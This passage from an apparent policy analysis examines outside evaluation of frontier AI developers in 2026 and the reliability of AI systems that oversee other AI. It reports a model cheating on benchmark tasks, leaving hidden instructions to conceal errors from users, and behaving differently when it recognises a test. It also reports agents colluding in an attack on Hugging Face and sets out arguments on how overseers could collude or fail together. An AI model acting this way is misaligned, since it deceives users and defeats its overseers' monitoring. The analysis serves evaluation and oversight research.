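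None of these payment methods would show whether an evaluator's work is good. In Gujarat, the repeat checks and the bonus did that, and of the changes made there, these have the best evidence of an effect of their own. The repeat assessments that the FRONTIER Act permits could do the same for AI if a second team redid one assessment in five, without the first team knowing which, and evaluators whose findings held up were paid more. Repeat assessments could start with the few evaluators that exist now, well before there are enough for a lottery.

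## What outside evaluators have been able to see, measure and publish

A second team can repeat an evaluator's work only if the developer gives it access, and both teams must be allowed to publish before readers can compare their results. In 2026 the leading developers gave outsiders more access than before, but they also negotiated the scope of each assessment and usually kept the right to delete passages from the public version.

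### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those months could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. A small one might consist of a few agents that copy themselves onto idle company machines and work on unassigned tasks over a weekend.

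Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast research was moving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the release of particular facts, METR wrote a public report covering all four.

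METR organized its evidence around whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might have a motive to try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

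That conclusion depends on how each company monitors its own agents, which evaluators could not have learned by testing a public chatbot. The companies had no right to approve the joint report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its work for approval.

METR acknowledges that a company could leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of its information, and that METR would not have announced the departure. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked the findings and left. The option to leave also gave the companies that stayed some bargaining power, since METR knew that an unhappy participant could withdraw its evidence.

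Companies could redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Omitting weak claims is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a loss because a regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the worst monitoring.

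### Reviews of Anthropic's own arguments

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

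METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published one review of the original and another of the anticipated version, and told readers to rely on the first. This is good practice, because if a company can fix its mistakes before the review appears, readers never learn how careful it was without a reviewer.

Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text of another report, on whether the same model might sabotage work at the company. METR (2026) then assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. This gave readers an outside check on whether it was reasonable to withhold the passages they couldn't see.

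### Promises of employee-level access

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to "slow the pace" at which they improve their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. He spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

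On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By that description, a company could honour the Accord without giving assessors anything like the access an employee has.

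Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces many of OpenAI's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and welcomes the choice of assessors. One of METR's tasks at OpenAI concerns a reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for good results.

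| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Company hardware, office space, and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval; limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff for four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, code, training records and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
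| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings, which researchers study with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the company's monitors | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Reports to come |
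| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use | Reports to come |

According to the broadcaster CNA, Anthropic may redact material such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. This permission is narrower than a right to remove anything confidential, though Anthropic will presumably have some say in what counts as an architectural detail.

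Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

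Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs no longer existed and OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

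Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read staff discussions on OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

How much these limits matter depends on the question. Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded a model for working against its developers, for which training records are better evidence than office chat. Someone investigating whether managers ignored a warning would need the chat. OpenAI's programme is therefore reasonably well designed for studying models but poorly designed for studying OpenAI itself. Mowshowitz rightly concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September promise.

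Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help could well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that wants outside assurance needs an evaluator whose main job is to inform outsiders.

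The new terms are at least better than those of a summer pilot in which METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The two groups could publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees' willingness to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made its employees more cautious. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

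The three allege that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said in his exit call it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denies sharing any. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

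OpenAI's account is very different. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They endorsed the letter's recommendation on monitoring and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They declined to argue the details publicly because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

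Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That has not happened, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, but the agreement doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him.

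An engineer who saw three colleagues lose their jobs, whatever the reason, will probably hesitate before answering an evaluator's awkward question. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what employees may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the list.

### Has Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a better test of access than any announcement because the work is finished. METR examined whether and how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

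METR's team saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff surveys, headcounts, and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and some topics were avoided in the interviews. Two Anthropic researchers spent a good deal of time collecting and analysing data and commenting on METR's work. They probably knew the subject better than anyone else, but their involvement meant that METR's evidence depended partly on the company it was assessing.

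METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

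According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

The result also depends on how METR does the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can easily check, so real progress may be slower than the index suggests.

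METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if research is moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old speed without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it treats the staff's claims of a twelvefold gain in productivity as very weak evidence.

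NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team, which isn't surprising given the wide range of estimates. "About twice" is best read as the middle of that range.

### The public and private versions of one report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

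METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement agreed with its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty that made the estimate interesting. Readers told "less than two" should also have been told that this indicator was only just below two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

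Anthropic let METR publish these findings, though they were unwelcome for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. Letting METR publish this conclusion is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic would release one that frightened both customers and investors.

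### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public material, and METR states that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

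Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what is causing the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk that worries METR. He says METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many of them match his own.

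This is a good reason to hide a training technique that saves months of work. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, because almost any good evidence about why research is accelerating might help a competitor accelerate too. Without seeing the cut passages, readers can't judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

The redactions weakened METR's forecast the most. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its understanding changed several times as it received more detail. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can look at the benchmark results behind METR's claim about the past year, but they have to take its more alarming claim about the next year largely on METR's word.

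Better evidence might not produce agreement. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. This makes the redactions a greater loss, since other experts might have interpreted the material differently.

Officials or a second evaluator could review the hidden evidence without full publication. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the complete report and has endorsed a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would get a verifier's report before the developer's lawyers could edit it. A second evaluator could read the 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. None of these steps would give competitors a roadmap unless someone leaked the report.

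McCandlish also says that the assessment is separate from the work of the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September, so no assessment like this one has yet tested the October terms. Staff surveys and records of how researchers use AI aren't customer data, privileged information or model architecture. If METR wants to publish such evidence next time, Anthropic will have to allow it or explain which exception applies.

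### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators can also get very different results from evidence they are free to publish. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs of METR's evaluation. The model's estimated 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and more than 270 hours if METR counts them as successes.

How METR scores cheating can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in METR's six runs of a long task, a model succeeds honestly twice, fails twice, and twice exploits a bug that makes the scoring program report a success. The success rate is 33% (two of six) if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% (two of four) if it discards them, and 67% (four of six) if it accepts what the scoring program reported.

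The highest rate in this example is only twice the lowest, whereas METR's highest time horizon is about 24 times its lowest. This gap can arise if success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate falls by five percentage points each time the task doubles in length, raising the rate by five points doubles the model's horizon, and raising it by 23 points makes the horizon about 24 times as long. The two higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

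Evaluators can score a run in which the model cheated as a failure, discard it, or count it as a success, and there is a reasonable case for each. A customer would call the run a failure because the model hasn't done the job. But the model might have been able to do the job honestly, in which case scoring the run as a failure underestimates its ability. Discarding the run avoids deciding, but if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, discarding those runs makes it look better than it is. Counting cheating as success is the least useful choice for measuring ordinary work, though finding an unknown bug in a test does take skill.

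The rate of cheating may matter more than any of the three horizons to someone deciding how closely to watch the model. An agent that can work for 11 hours but sometimes fakes its results needs closer supervision than one that can work just as long and admits when it fails. An evaluator should therefore publish all three horizons and the number of runs in which the model cheated.

The success rate an evaluator chooses can change the result, as can cheating. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, the model's time horizon was about 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR also thought that the upper end of its range, more than 20 hours, probably reflected noise from limited data. A company could truthfully advertise a horizon of nearly five hours for a model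 that a cautious customer could fairly consider unreliable on half-hour tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can distort the result without exploiting any bug. According to UA.News, earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of an evaluator's tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 2% of the rest, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

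The evaluator could try to correct for this by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it noticed the test. If the model mentions the test in half of all runs, the evaluator might discard those runs and conclude that the true rate is 0.8%. This is still less than half the real rate, because the model also recognised the test in many of the remaining runs without mentioning it. The correction works only if the model's written reasoning is a fairly complete record of what affected its behaviour.

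Test awareness could also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for a game might do something reckless that it wouldn't do with a real company's files. But wrongly concluding that a model is safe is usually the more dangerous mistake.

More realistic tests help, but Anthropic's attempt removed only about half of the visible signs that its models recognized they were being tested. Records of real work are a better remedy, since the model had no test to notice. Access to those records is the best reason to embed evaluators. Apollo's team at OpenAI will use both kinds of evidence, examining whether strong tests can provoke subversion and whether models have attempted any during internal use.

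Apollo will also examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. OpenAI has already published one worrying example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, UA.News reports. OpenAI was able to find those instructions, but an evaluator who relies on written reasoning can't be sure that the next model will be as easy to read. The dismissed employees' request that OpenAI preserve the ability to read models' reasoning therefore matters to outside evaluators as well.

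### What accountants have already settled

An accountant would find much of this strange. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for £3,000 and receives all the money on the first day. If it provides the same service throughout, accounting rules spread the income evenly over the three years, so any competent auditor will arrive at £1,000 for the first year. If the company withholds important evidence, the rules require the auditor to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, depending on how much is missing.

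Accountants generally agree on what they are estimating, even when they disagree on matters of judgment such as how many customers will fail to pay, and companies have to explain the important assumptions in their accounts. AI evaluators are still deciding whether to count a task as a success when the AI system faked the result.

METR has begun to borrow from this system. Its redaction summaries resemble an auditor's opinion because METR uses them to tell readers whether missing information affected the conclusions. In the pilot, however, METR decided for itself which redactions to mention, and in November it could disclose the redactions only because its agreement with Anthropic allowed it. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor and the public.

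Some of those standards would be easy to write now. Evaluators could agree to report results with cheating runs counted in each of the three ways, and to state how often a model showed signs of recognising a test. Developers could list the permitted reasons for redaction before the work starts, and give up the option to withdraw without saying so. Agreeing on how to measure how much AI is speeding up research will take longer, since METR's calculations ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 at a single company.

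Standards for AI will also need replacing more often than accounting rules. A standard from early 2025 might sensibly have required every evaluator to use METR's tasks, but by May 2026 those tasks were too easy for the best models.

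## Do AI systems fail, or cooperate, together?

A better standard won't help much if the AI systems that apply it all overlook the same faults. Every plan in which AI checks AI relies on one system to catch what another missed, and this can go wrong in two ways. In a correlated failure, two overseers unintentionally miss the same fault more often than they would if their errors were independent. In collusion, AI systems that are supposed to check one another work together to undermine those checks. Researchers have measured correlated failures many times, but the debate about collusion still rests mostly on argument.

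### What a second overseer adds

Suppose two overseers each miss a fault with probability p. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is p × p, or p². If they tend to miss the same faults, the chance is higher:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the overseers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the overseers always miss the same faults.

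If two overseers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 1% of faults get past both, or 10 in every 1,000. If r is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, or 55 in every 1,000. When one overseer misses a fault, the other then has a 55% chance of missing it too, compared with 10% if r is 0.

| Correlation (r) | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
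| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlated errors increase the share of faults missed proportionally more when the overseers are good. At r = 0.5, two overseers that each miss 10% of faults let through 5.5 times as many as two independent overseers with the same miss rate would. If each misses only 1%, they let through about 50 times as many. The formula assumes that one objection is enough to stop an action. If both overseers have to object, adding the second one lets more faults through.

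### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers faced this problem long before they had AI overseers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. A simpler form with two programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. The case for the method depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

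Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran each version on a million more tests and checked its answers against those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

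The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of those same tests.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

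Knight and Leveson also warned that their result came from one fairly small program and might not extend to others. They wrote that N-version programming could still be useful, but that engineers shouldn't calculate its reliability as if failures were independent. Some of the method's supporters objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing the work.

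AI models have much more in common than the students, who shared little beyond a specification and some similar courses. Developers train the models on many of the same web pages and books, so there is less reason to expect them to fail independently.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, which covered 349 models and mostly used questions with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

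These percentages can't go straight into the formula, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement also comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead every model, so agreement alone doesn't show that the models think alike. Shared errors are still a risk for anyone who relies on the models, because a fault that looks harmless to every overseer gets through.

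Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for a different problem. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, even if they have nothing in common. They therefore match on 82% of questions by chance. The researchers measured how far the actual agreement exceeds the chance level, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

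similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified case where the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

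This favouritism can arise without loyalty, because a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same developer. Judges also underrated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions that they would have got wrong. If a company uses an older model to check a newer one, the older model could therefore approve mistakes that both models make and flag good work that is beyond its own ability.

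### Does similarity grow with capability?

Two 2025 studies suggest that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models and estimated that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 points more often than other pairs.

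A plausible explanation is that better training removes mistakes unique to one model faster than mistakes it shares with other models. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, includes this assumption in its mathematics and cites both studies in support.

If that is right, a rising correlation is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose two overseers each miss 10 faults in 100, and two of those are the same faults. The correlation between their misses is about 0.11. Later versions each miss only four, including the same two. The correlation has risen to about 0.48, but the number of faults that get past both overseers is still two. The pair is no worse than before, but it is also no better, even though each overseer has improved.

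Results from 2026 mostly agree with the earlier studies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often AI judges make the same error when choosing the better of two answers. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The average between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was 0.07. Across all six frontier judges, the average was 0.44. By a standard statistical formula, pooling six such judges provides about as much evidence as pooling 1.9 independent ones. The experiment doesn't show why the frontier judges' errors were so correlated.

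Even the average correlation between pairs of models leads to underestimates of how often larger groups fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models, including 15 at the frontier. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%, about a thirtieth of that. On a harder set of 200 questions, all 15 were wrong on 3%, compared with a predicted 0.5%. Using only one model per developer didn't close the gap.

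The likely reason is that nearly all the models get the same few questions wrong, and an average over all the questions hides this. The paper compares this to a known flaw in the models that bankers used for bundles of debt. Faulty answer keys might explain some of these shared errors, because a wrong official answer makes every correct model look mistaken. But a company that plans to add a tenth or fifteenth AI overseer should still expect less benefit from it than the pairwise formula suggests.

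*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Forecasting is also a poor stand-in for oversight. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, whereas a fault in an agent's work usually leaves evidence that someone could find.

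*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) goes against the trend. It gave models a "fidelity deviation" score on each of 62 tasks, where lower is better. Claude and Gemini did best by a wide margin, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.12. The weaker models failed alike, with an average correlation of 0.90. The set of tasks is small and the measure is unusual, so this result doesn't outweigh the larger studies, but it suggests that strong models needn't resemble each other on every kind of work.

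Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Overseers that search an agent's logs for sabotage have a different task, and their misses could be more or less correlated. The studies are good grounds for rejecting an untested claim of independence, but a company can't assume that the 0.42 correlation applies to its own monitors.

### The argument that capable systems would collude

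Correlated overseers make the same mistakes by accident, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently capable ones would help each other on purpose. He expects that 20 AI systems far more intelligent than people, all with different goals, would cooperate with one another and not with humanity, because each could study the others' code and work out whether they would keep a bargain. People couldn't take part because they can't read the code that well.

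He gives the example of an AI that designs tiny machines and another that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the world with staples and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the world with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it.

AI systems with different goals could still collude, just as two burglars who want to spend the money differently can still agree to split it. Different goals would prevent collusion only if the systems wanted exactly opposite things, or gained more by exposing the plot than by joining it.

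Drexler disagrees, and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he restates his earlier argument that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish and extremely capable systems. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, interact repeatedly and still succeed if one drops out. It is hardest among many different systems that have narrow channels of communication, make one-off decisions, have little information about one another's situation, and fail if a single member defects.

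Drexler thinks designers have ordinary reasons to choose the second arrangement. Someone who wants good answers will ask several systems for proposals and have others look for flaws. Each system needs only the information relevant to its job, and using the same fixed version of a model for each new problem gives more consistent results. The division of work in his open agency model would create many of these conditions.

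An example with invented numbers shows where the two arguments differ. Twenty systems check one another, and people will stop any plot that even one of them reports. Each system values a successful plot at 100 and the reward for reporting one at 10. Joining is therefore the better choice only if a system thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other 19 will all keep quiet. If it thinks each of them has an independent 85% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do is about 5%, and it should report the plot. If it puts each system's chance at 95%, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 38%, and it should join.

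Drexler's conditions make each system less sure of what the others will do. Yudkowsky's systems are nearly certain because they can verify one another's intentions. Copies of a single model could be nearly certain without such verification, because each can expect the others to reason as it does.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that AI systems will be able to verify one another's commitments, which nobody has tested at the level of ability he has in mind. He says that human-level intelligences couldn't do it. The AuditBench experiments suggested that current tools for reading a model's internal activity are weak. The argument also assumes that the systems have lasting goals of their own that are worth conspiring for. An overseer that only answers questions, like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, might have no such goals.

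Drexler needs to show only that some arrangement would prevent collusion, which is easier than showing that every arrangement would. But he assumes that designers can make the systems truly different, keep their communication narrow and recognise a correct accusation. The research on correlated errors casts doubt on whether designers can make the systems different enough, at least for frontier models. Designers may also be unable to recognise a correct accusation when the plot is too technical for people to follow, since they would have to ask other AI systems whether to believe the accuser.

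Both arguments concern systems more capable than any that researchers have tested. Drexler's is more useful now, because companies can act on it whether or not Yudkowsky is right about the distant future. A company that checks a model with another copy of the same model meets almost none of Drexler's conditions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated in ways the company did not want during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

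About 500 agents communicated but did not join the attack. They did not necessarily refuse, since METR found that at its height the vast majority of the agents then in contact were taking part. The incident is strong evidence against assuming that agents are isolated just because they were designed to be. Anyone who relies on Drexler's narrow channels needs to keep checking that the channels really are narrow.

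This is much weaker evidence that different companies' models would conspire. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research investigator, reports in a summary of the same title that one internal OpenAI model was the main participant and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Both are OpenAI models, so in the terms Levinson and Pildes used for American politics, the agents all belonged to one party. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to reason alike, so an argument that persuades one agent to join will probably persuade hundreds.

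The agents were also taking a test, not overseeing one another, and had no reward for reporting misconduct. The incident therefore didn't test Drexler's reply. A proper experiment would have models from several developers check one another, give them incentives both to collude and to report collusion, and count how often each happens. Varying the number of developers would show whether diversity helps.

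### What might make overseers differ

The most obvious way to vary the overseers is to use models from different developers, which helps a little. In the 349-model set, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by 7.6. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that frontier judges from different companies still shared many errors, so a difference in developer is little evidence that two overseers err independently.

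A weaker model may be a better second overseer than another frontier model if its misses are less correlated with the first overseer's. Suppose a frontier overseer misses 10% of faults. If a second frontier overseer also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.42 between their misses, the pair miss 4.8%. Using an open model that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.07, would reduce that to 2.8%. If the correlation stays that low, the weaker model remains the better partner until it misses nearly 40% of faults. It would probably raise more false alarms, though, which somebody would have to review.

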